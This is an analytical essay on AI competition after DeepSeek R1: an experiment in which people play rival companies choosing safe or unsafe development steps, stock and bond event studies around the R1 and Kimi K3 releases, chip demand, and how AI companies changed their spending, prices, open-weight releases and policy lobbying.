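Players in these experiments chose only how hard to try. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also let them take risks to go faster. They analysed the choices of 338 people, whom they had recruited online, paired up and asked to act as rival technology companies. The rules were as follows:

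- In each round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps.
- An unsafe move also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did.
- From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
- The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Level players split the prize.
- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were unsafe.

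Even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, players had a strong incentive to take a small risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright but has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, and so earns about 99 units on average. A player who makes only unsafe moves earns about 12 on average.

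The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their moves. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves.

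The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing the first results. Its members chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. However, they were recruited later and from a different mix of countries. The difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds and excluded the first round.

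The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not planned in advance. They used 2,888 choices to estimate what made an unsafe move more likely. The main results come from two versions of the calculation, one of which accounts for each player's first-round choice.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Ignoring the first-round choice | Including the first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
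| Opponent's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Being one step further ahead, after two safe moves | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of position if the player's own last move was unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. For a player with an even chance of choosing the unsafe move, a coefficient of 0.607 raises that chance to 65 per cent, and one of −0.296 lowers it to 43 per cent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

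The effect of position is too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. It is barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other, and a p-value that close to 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers have tried several unplanned calculations. The effect also applies only when both players have just played safe. For a player who has just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the coefficients add up to +0.170, so being ahead goes with slightly more risk-taking. In simpler versions, which assume that position has the same effect on everyone, the estimate is also slightly positive, but not significant.

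The rules may have hidden a real effect, though. A player could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the opponent, so the leaders tended to be people who liked unsafe moves. This would make leaders look reckless even if falling behind did push people to take risks. Including the first-round choice partly corrects for this and makes the position effect somewhat larger.

However, the payoffs encouraged trailing players to take risks. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 units without risking one. Given this incentive, one would have expected position to have a stronger effect.

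The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor in the exploratory analysis, but this result also depends on the method. The researchers' planned analysis allowed for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe moves than others. There, the player's own last move was the strongest predictor, at −0.620, so people who had just taken a risk were less likely to take another. The effect of the opponent's last move fell to 0.282 and was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Allowing for differences between pairs may have removed some of the influence players had on each other, so the smaller figure is not necessarily the better estimate.

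Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn more. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing the unsafe move did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start with a safe move and then copy the opponent. The model roughly reproduced the differences between the groups, but this only weakly supports the model because the researchers chose its strategies after seeing the data.

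The threat of such copying also sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players in this experiment seemed to retaliate, yet they chose the unsafe move more than half the time. Retaliation is a weak threat when a race lasts about nine rounds and half a step can win the whole prize. Silipo found something similar in a 2005 experiment on patent races in which players could agree to cooperate. Kassab and Xie report that players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but that cooperation broke down as they approached the finish. These results suggest that near-parity may not lead to restraint if AI companies believe a decisive breakthrough is near.

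### Stakes and information

The sums in these races were small, and the players were individuals who spent at most an hour or two on the task. AI companies have boards, investors and much more time to think. A board might stop an executive from overspending for the pleasure of winning, though its members might also feel the same rivalry. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of a response than for its size.

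Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also differed from most models of AI races in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when their risks fall on others.

The biggest difference between these experiments and the R1 case is what the players knew. In the experiments by Fernández Domingos and Han and by Kassab and Xie, players could see each other's progress after every round, so, unlike before R1, the perceived gap always matched the measured one. Chowdhury and colleagues list the information players receive as one factor in overspending, but that does not show how a leader reacts on learning that a rival is closer than expected.

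Experimenters could match the R1 case more closely by hiding progress for several rounds and then revealing it to only some pairs. Leaders in the two groups would have the same actual lead on average, so any difference in their later effort would come from the news. Experimenters could also tell some pairs that the cost of effort had fallen, with or without the news about progress, to separate the effects of the two kinds of news that arrived together in January 2025.

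## What share and bond prices show

R1 surprised investors in a way that players in laboratory races rarely experience. Investors had money at stake, and market prices showed their response day by day. Companies that supply computing power had the heaviest losses in January 2025, which suggests that investors took R1 mainly as news about cost. They seem to have expected the AI industry to need fewer chips than planned, but it has since bought far more.

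### How an event study works

An event study compares a price around a dated event with what the price would normally have done. For shares, the simplest version assumes that

R = α + β·M

Here R is the share's return on a given day, M is the whole market's return that day, α is the share's average return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

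If Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2, the formula predicts a 3 per cent fall in its shares on 27 January 2025, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 per cent. The shares actually fell 17 per cent, so the abnormal return was −14 per cent. This probably understates the abnormal fall, because Nvidia made up roughly 6.5 per cent of the index and its own fall accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.5 points.

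Researchers also have to choose a window, the days over which they measure the effect. This is difficult for R1 because DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, a public holiday in the United States, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, so a window of two days after the release would miss the reaction. Researchers could measure only 27 January, but choosing that day because prices fell partly assumes that R1 caused the fall, since any other bad news that day would be counted as an effect of R1.

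A longer window avoids that problem but adds noise. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 per cent a day, it varies by about 5 per cent over six trading days and 9 per cent over 21. An effect of 3 per cent might be visible over one day but would be indistinguishable from noise over 21.

### The fall on 27 January

Taboga measured price changes around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. His window for R1 covers one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. His window for K3 covers two trading days.

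| Index or company | R1, 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 16–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
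| MiniMax | No listed shares | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No listed shares | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. The SOX index had its largest one-day fall since March 2020, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin*.

Shares in Vistra and Constellation Energy, two American electricity producers, also fell that day, by about 28 and 21 per cent. Both had soared on hopes of selling power to data centres. These falls are some of the best evidence for how investors understood R1, because electricity producers do not compete with DeepSeek and would lose only if data centres needed less power.

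The gains fit the same explanation. Meta buys large numbers of chips and gives its models away, so a cheaper published method could save it money. Alibaba and Tencent could also use DeepSeek's methods, and investors may have revised their opinion of Chinese AI companies.

However, share prices were bound to show the effect of cost more clearly than the effect of competition, because the companies with the most to fear from a new rival, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares. Shares in Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, fell only 2.1 per cent, but OpenAI was a small part of Microsoft's business.

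Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 per cent on 28 January, recovering a little under half of the loss. Measured to the end of that day, the fall was under 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent a day earlier. Some investors had presumably sold in a hurry or because others were selling.

R1 was also unusual among AI releases because it moved Nvidia's shares. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined Nvidia's share price around 30 releases by American companies. Apart from short stretches early in the periods they studied, the price moved much as it did around randomly chosen dates.

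### Gains for companies that use AI

Cheaper AI should help the companies that buy it. In the week of the market fall, some people in the industry already expected value to move to those companies. Fortune's *deepseek what it means for tech stocks ai startups* (2025) quotes Vaibhav Srivastav, a researcher at Hugging Face, who thought the lasting advantage lay in "the application layer", the products that companies build with models.

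Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tested this on about 3,500 listed American firms. Zhao searched transcripts of the firms' 2023 and 2024 calls with investors for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and classed the 733 firms that had used at least one such term as exposed. The main sample excluded AI providers and their hardware suppliers, and the test covered the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

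Exposed firms gained 1.2 per cent relative to the others, after adjusting for market movements, industry and characteristics such as size and profitability. Firms that had talked only about older kinds of AI had no significant gain. The effect was stronger for young firms and firms short of money, which have most to gain from a free model. It was also stronger for firms that spend heavily on research, perhaps because they can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending secrets to a supplier.

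The AI providers and hardware suppliers that Zhao had set aside lost 4.6 per cent on average over the same days. This group contained seven large technology companies and every firm in the computer and electronic equipment industries, many of which have little to do with AI. The firms in the group that had discussed generative AI lost more than the rest.

Based on the exposed firms' combined value of $16.7 trillion, Zhao estimated that they gained about $200 billion relative to less exposed firms. Because this gain is relative, subtracting it from Nvidia's loss would not give the net effect of R1.

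The 1.2 per cent figure is plausible but less certain than Zhao's margin of error implies. That margin treats firms as independent once the adjustments are made, but all the firms were measured over the same six days, and software shares tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. Donald Trump's inauguration also fell on the day of R1's release. To check for such problems, Zhao classed firms by how often they mentioned tariffs instead, and separately moved the window to the days before the release. Neither check produced a significant effect, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule it out.

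Exposed firms also continued to do better than others for about a month. Zhao took this as a sign that the first gain had not been an overreaction, but it could equally mean that something else was favouring those firms in early 2025. What the firms did afterwards is better support. They were more likely than others to tell investors that they were adopting DeepSeek or similar open models, and to use DeepSeek in code they published. *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (Zhao, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, repeated the 1.2 per cent result.

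### Chinese shares

Zhao found a larger effect in China, where firms had no official access to ChatGPT. Of 922 Chinese companies that answered a question about DeepSeek between March and July 2025, 23 per cent said they had deployed it and another 32 per cent said they planned to.

In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, Li studied 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China. The paper appeared in conference proceedings, a modest venue, and its results depend heavily on choices that should not matter much. Li measured abnormal returns against an index of 300 large companies, then against an index of 1,000 smaller ones.

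| Window, in trading days around 20 January | Against the large-company index | Against the smaller-company index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 before to 1 after | −1.8% | −2.1% |
| 5 before to 5 after | −0.1% | −3.0% |
| 10 before to 10 after | +4.6% | −3.2% |
| Release day to 10 after | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| Release day to 20 after | +3.6% | −4.2% |

Over the 20 days after R1's release, Li's table shows a gain with one index and a loss with the other, which doesn't support Li's conclusion that R1 had a significant positive effect whichever index is used. The statistical tests also count each company once for every day in the window. This turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations in an 11-day window and makes the results look about three times as precise as they are.

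One of Li's results does look reliable. The 38 companies that supply computing power, including makers of chips and servers, gained 15 per cent in the ten days after the release and 29 per cent in twenty, well above the difference that the choice of index made for the whole sample. If investors everywhere had believed that R1 would reduce demand for computing, these companies' shares should have fallen along with Nvidia's. Investors in China may have expected cheap domestic models to create new demand, or Chinese suppliers to win business that export controls kept from Nvidia.

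### How the reaction to Kimi K3 differed

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the main American indices fell almost exactly as much as they had after R1, but different companies bore the losses. Nvidia lost 4.6 per cent, while Zhipu lost more than a third of its value and MiniMax about a sixth.

Taboga attributes this to cost. R1's low costs had given investors a reason to doubt forecasts of chip sales, but K3's costs did not. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

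So K3 mainly gave customers another strong model to choose from, which put companies selling similar models most at risk. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on that index until K3 arrived. MiniMax had been the only company with an open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but their shares hardly fell. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses and many existing customers, which let them make money from AI whoever has the best model.

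The contrast between the Chinese companies is fairly weak evidence, because Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025 and might also have crashed after R1 if they had been. Companies that traded on both occasions offer a safer comparison. Nvidia fell almost four times as far after R1 as after K3, even though the K3 window was a day longer. Meta and Amazon, which buy huge quantities of computing equipment, rose after R1 and fell after K3. That is roughly what one would expect if only R1 had brought news of lower costs.

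Taboga warns that his figures are plain price changes, not adjusted for what the market would normally have done, and that the exact limits of the windows are somewhat arbitrary. He also notes that companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and that in July 2026 investors were reassessing chip shares generally and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Nvidia's 4.6 per cent fall may therefore have had little to do with K3. The figures also don't set an upper limit on either model's effect, since unrelated good news could have offset part of a larger fall.

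By 2026 traders could also bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic through contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. After K3, OpenAI's contract fell 5.0 per cent and Anthropic's 1.8 per cent. Few people trade these contracts, so their prices are a rough guide at best. Both falls were much smaller than Zhipu's, which fits Taboga's view that American companies had more protection from a new rival.

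### Government bonds

A share price depends on one company's profits, whereas the yield on a government bond (the annual return from holding it until it is repaid) depends on the whole economy. On 27 January 2025 the yield on two-year US government bonds fell by up to 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), according to a Reuters column that Zawya republished. Traders also became confident that the US central bank would cut interest rates twice that year. The columnist, Mike Dolan, thought traders might simply have been moving money out of shares and into something safe, which is probably the main explanation.

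Economists have looked for slower effects that might show what investors believe about AI's long-term future. In standard theory, people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or fear that AI will kill everyone, so either belief pushes interest rates up.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. In the July 2026 version of their paper, long-term US yields fell around the release dates of major models, by more than 10 basis points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They compared the falls with those around 5,000 sets of random dates. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not with a window of 30 (p = 0.132).

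The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Taken literally, a simple model implies that the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi considered these numbers surprisingly large and discussed other explanations. For example, AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

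Their main sample covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, but none from DeepSeek. When they extended the sample to 44 dates by adding Meta and DeepSeek releases, including R1, they found a similar but statistically weaker pattern.

R1 may have influenced the main results anyway. The sample includes a Google model released on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released the next day. The windows for both contain 27 January, so any fall in yields that day is counted as part of the effect of these two American models. This probably matters little to the overall finding, because yields still fell around the more encouraging releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates.

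*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds more open-weight models to an earlier version of the study. The sample has 47 releases, of which 23, including R1, are open. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The evidence for the fall is stronger than for the rise, which was harder to distinguish from the general trend in some checks. The difference between the two groups held up better than the rise did. Across all releases, the average effect was close to zero.

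It is unclear why open models would raise long-term interest rates. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead many more companies to borrow and invest in AI, or that investors might expect them to bring faster growth or greater danger. The release dates could also have coincided with other events that moved bond prices.

Among open releases, bond yields moved in much the same way for Chinese and non-Chinese models. How far a model was behind the best one available at the time also made no clear difference. If bond investors cared greatly about which country was winning, one might expect both to matter. But only nine of the open releases were Chinese, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

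The bond studies provide little evidence about R1 itself. DeepSeek had released V3 less than four weeks earlier, so the 15-day windows for the two models overlap in Björkegren's study, and the effect of a single release can't be separated from everything else that moved interest rates that month. Two-year yields fell on 27 January, which doesn't match the average rise in yields after open releases, although that rise was in longer-term bonds.

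### What happened to the demand for chips

Nvidia's sales grew quickly after R1's release, though they should have suffered if R1 had meant that the industry needed less computing power. Taboga gives revenue of $44 billion for the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion for the same quarter a year later, a rise of about 86 per cent. Large technology companies kept raising their capital expenditure over that year.

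Selling Nvidia in January 2025 could still have been reasonable, because a share price reflects a range of possible futures. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that R1's methods would halve Nvidia's future profits, and expected no change otherwise, the shares should have fallen by about 17 per cent, even though those investors thought Nvidia would probably be fine. The feared fall in profits has not happened, so giving it a high probability now looks like a mistake, but one outcome is not enough to determine what the right probability was.

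The usual explanation for the growth is the Jevons effect. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Greater efficiency makes each use cheaper, so people find more uses. Total consumption rises if the extra use outweighs the saving.

How a more efficient method affects total demand for computing depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task to a tenth, and the price falls in proportion. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage rise in use for each 1 per cent fall in price), use rises by a factor of 10^ε and the total computing required changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1).

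| Elasticity, ε | Use of AI | Total computing required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as much |

Investors who sold Nvidia because of R1's efficiency were in effect betting that the elasticity was below 1, at least for the next few years. The strong form of the Jevons effect requires it to be above 1.

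Use of AI grew rapidly after R1 came out. Taboga estimated that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to models from many companies, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times the starting level. By then, the closed models of the four leading American companies were handling 39 times as many tokens as at the start. Their share of the traffic slipped only from 64 to 62 per cent in the first year, then fell to 23 per cent in the following six months. R1 was therefore not followed by a quick shift away from American models, at least on this marketplace.

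OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, and some of its growth came from new customers discovering the site. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of use, because reasoning models and agents consume many more of them for each task. Taboga counts this as one of the reasons demand for chips held up, but it reflects a change in what the models do rather than the response to lower prices that the Jevons effect describes. Models also improved a great deal over those eighteen months, which would probably have increased use even at the old prices.

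The growth in chip sales fits the Jevons effect, but to measure that effect, researchers would need to know how much computing customers would have bought if prices had stayed the same. Rivalry between AI companies could produce similar growth. In the one-prize contest, companies that learn of a cheaper method keep their budgets and buy more effort, and they may spend more if the news also makes a rival look closer. Researchers cannot tell from Nvidia's revenue how much of the growth came from customers using more AI and how much came from AI companies trying to stay ahead of each other.

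## What companies did

The largest buyers of AI chips had to explain their spending to investors within days of Nvidia's fall, and none of the four biggest cut its plans for 2025. But they had already announced or signalled most of that spending, and OpenAI had scheduled the product it released that week before the fall. DeepSeek's influence is easier to document in smaller decisions, such as how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users and which companies gave their models away.

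In the table, "planned" means the company had announced the action, or something very similar, before 27 January 2025. "Changed" means the company reversed an earlier position or named DeepSeek as a reason for the action.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announce the Stargate data centres | Planned |
| 24 January | Meta plans capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for the year | Planned |
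| 29 January | Microsoft keeps its spending level until June | Planned |
| 29 January | Microsoft starts offering R1 to its cloud customers | Changed |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Planned |
| 2 February | OpenAI announces Deep Research | Unclear |
| 4 February | Alphabet plans to spend $75 billion | Increase planned, amount unclear |
| 6 February | Amazon plans to spend about $100 billion | Increase planned, amount unclear |
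| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Changed |
| 14 February | Baidu says it will release its models' weights | Changed |
| 24 February | Alibaba announces a three-year investment plan | Unclear |
| 19 March | Tencent says it needs fewer new chips than it expected | Changed |
| 15 April | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals to its safety policy | Unclear |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases the open-weight gpt-oss models | Changed |

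### Spending plans in early 2025

Stargate is a venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced it at the White House on 21 January, with a target of $500 billion over four years. That was one day after R1 came out and six days before the market fall. The partners must have begun negotiating well before R1's release, and the press had reported on an OpenAI project called Stargate in March 2024. Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had timed R1 to undermine Stargate. Mercer and colleagues reported this theory but noted that DeepSeek might simply have wanted to finish before the Chinese New Year.

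Meta's plan also came before the alarm. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had announced it the week before Meta's earnings call on 29 January, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending*. Microsoft had confirmed in early January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year ending that June. GeekWire did not find the figure very surprising, given what Microsoft had told investors in the autumn. On its earnings call, also on 29 January, Microsoft (2025) said it expected to spend about $22.6 billion in each of the next two quarters, the same as in the last one, and that spending would probably grow more slowly in the following financial year.

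Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, 29 per cent more than analysts had expected, RTÉ reported. But the plan was consistent with what Alphabet's finance chief had told investors in October 2024, when she said spending would rise again in 2025 by a smaller percentage than in 2024. Spending rose 63 per cent in 2024, and the new plan implied a rise of 43 per cent. Amazon had spent $26.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and meant to continue at that pace, according to GeekWire. That comes to about $105 billion a year, so Amazon had reached its new rate of spending before DeepSeek released R1.

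Analysts asked all four companies about DeepSeek. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said DeepSeek had "some real innovations" and that people would use more AI as it became cheaper. He added that Microsoft was used to falling costs, because software improvements had typically made each generation of models more than ten times cheaper to run for the same performance. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon’s profit is suddenly going through the roof* that Andy Jassy of Amazon also expected cheaper AI to increase total spending. Sundar Pichai praised DeepSeek's team on Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* but said Google's Flash models were among the most efficient available, even compared with V3 and R1.

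These are versions of the Jevons argument, and the executives making it had already committed the money. They had a better reason to keep spending, which did not depend on DeepSeek. Microsoft and Alphabet both said they could not meet customers' demand for AI computing, and Microsoft had almost $300 billion of signed contracts to fulfil.

Zuckerberg was the least certain, telling analysts it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" on what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending, according to the transcript published by Steiner (2025). He would still bet on building more infrastructure, because reasoning models need more computing power each time they answer and Meta had billions of users to serve. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) thought DeepSeek could make that spending look "bloated, not visionary".

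Capital expenditure is only a rough measure of effort in AI. Meta's finance chief said on the same call that most of the company's 2025 capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Amazon's total includes spending on warehouses and shops.

### Whether growth changed after R1

The next table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. Figures for past years come from the companies' accounts, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's entry in the third column assumes that it kept spending $22.6 billion a quarter all year, although it had announced that pace only for the first half.

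| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, as planned in early February | 2025, actual | 2026, as planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 100 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 75 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 60–65 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 90 | 118 | 170 |
| Total (rounded) | 150 | 245 | 330 | 410 | 720–740 |
| Growth on the year before | | 64% | 34% | 67% | 78% |

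Spending grew about as fast in 2025 as it had in 2024, so the annual totals show no change in trend after R1. Growth would have slowed markedly under the plans of early February, but the companies spent about $80 billion more than those plans implied.

Most of the increases in spending forecasts came well after the alarm over DeepSeek. Meta raised its forecast in April, partly because hardware had become more expensive. Alphabet raised its forecast in July, citing demand from cloud customers, and again in October. Microsoft dropped its forecast of slower spending growth only in October. If alarm over R1 had driven these increases, the companies would presumably have revised their plans sooner, though data centres take time to build and companies may prefer to announce large increases in stages.

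Spending then grew faster in 2026. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised this to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Fitzgerald put third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84 per cent of what the companies had spent in all of 2024. Amazon listed chips, robotics and satellites alongside AI as reasons for its increase. According to Goldman (2026), Meta was racing to catch up after a poor 2025, but the rivals she named were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them Chinese.

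### OpenAI's release dates

On 27 January Sam Altman wrote on the social network X that "we will pull up some releases". He did not say which ones.

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. It seems to have planned this timing before R1 came out, although Mercer and colleagues described the release as a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that it would be ready in about two weeks. R1 may have influenced the terms of the release, because Altman didn't announce until 23 January that free ChatGPT users would get the model too.

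On 2 February, OpenAI announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Mercer and colleagues mentioned speculation that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but thought it was too early to tell. OpenAI could not have built Deep Research in a week. It could have shortened the final preparations to launch sooner, but no public evidence shows that it did.

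R1's effect on visible reasoning is much better documented. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it was hiding the model's full chain of reasoning partly for competitive advantage. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, Altman promised to show a more detailed version, writing "credit to R1 for updating us", and OpenAI made the change on 6 February. Users still saw a rewritten version of the reasoning, so OpenAI adopted part of what people had liked about R1 without giving competitors the raw text to train on.

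### Prices

OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini. This was 63 per cent less than the price of o1-mini, its previous small reasoning model, but still twice R1's price. Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days, but didn't name the products. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent and attributed the cut to running the model more efficiently.

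Microsoft made a feature based on o1 free to all users of its Copilot assistant on 29 January. Nadella attributed this to falling running costs. Anthropic left its main price unchanged when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but it let users see the model's reasoning.

It is hard to say how much R1 contributed to the price cuts of 2025, because prices had already been falling quickly for years. Amodei gave the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark, and cost about a tenth as much.

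American companies kept most of their customers without matching DeepSeek's prices. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, according to research cited by Taboga, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. But some customers left. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

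### The turn to open weights

OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In the Reddit session, Altman said that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about this, but that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the company's top priority. At the end of March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model, then delayed it twice. The company published gpt-oss, in two sizes, on 5 August.

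Altman later told CNBC that without a release like gpt-oss, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open-source models. He said this was a large factor in the decision, though not the only one. By August several Chinese companies were offering such models, and he did not separate R1's effect from that of the others.

Taboga also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weight models that American companies released after R1. These two are weaker evidence of a change because both model families had existed since 2024. Taboga compares the releases to established software companies' adoption of open-source programs after the 1990s. A company can give away one part of a product and still earn money from the services around it. Microsoft and Amazon could earn money this way from DeepSeek's own model, and both offered R1 to their cloud customers before the end of January.

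Meta had been the leading American supporter of open weights. On the January call with analysts, Zuckerberg predicted that one open-source standard would spread around the world and said it should be American. He said DeepSeek had "only strengthened our conviction". But six months later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

### What companies asked governments to do

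AI companies used R1 to argue for different policies. Amodei wanted tighter export controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He thought American companies would have those chips, but was unsure whether Chinese companies would too.

If they did, he wrote, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If they did not, the United States and its allies would have at least a temporary lead, which they might make permanent by using AI to build better AI. He did not expect controls to stop every shipment, but he thought that while smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, $100 billion would be hard to hide. He also wanted to ban Nvidia's H20, a chip that was still legal to sell to China and was better suited to running models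 than to training them.

DeepSeek's record is a poor test of Amodei's argument, because he thought export controls mattered for a scale of computing that DeepSeek had not reached. His argument depends on whether powerful AI needs millions of chips and whether officials can stop shipments of that size. It would be much weaker if developers needed only tens of thousands.

In March 2025 companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls, more electricity for data centres and government testing of AI models for security risks. It supported the request for testing by noting that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws, the freedom to train on copyrighted material and help with building infrastructure.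 Google made similar requests about state laws and copyright, but complained that export rules overburdened American cloud companies.

Nvidia disagreed with Amodei about the export controls. On 27 January it called R1 an excellent advance and said that DeepSeek had used chips that complied with the export rules. It added that running such models would still take large numbers of Nvidia's chips. That May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China already had capable AI, so the controls could no longer prevent it. He said they had instead cost Nvidia sales and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. By his figures, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He also argued that if the world's developers built on Chinese chips as a result, the United States would lose influence over the technology.

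Nvidia stood to gain from weaker controls, but others with no chips to sell made similar arguments. Brookings warned that broad controls could cost American companies sales without doing much for American leadership. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) quotes the economist Keyu Jin, who thought the restrictions had "mobilized the entire nation" to develop advanced chips. Gordon also reports that DeepSeek was using Huawei's chips to run its models. Amodei doubted that Chinese chips could compete soon. Both sides could be right over different periods, since a shortage can slow Chinese developers for several years while helping Chinese chipmakers grow.

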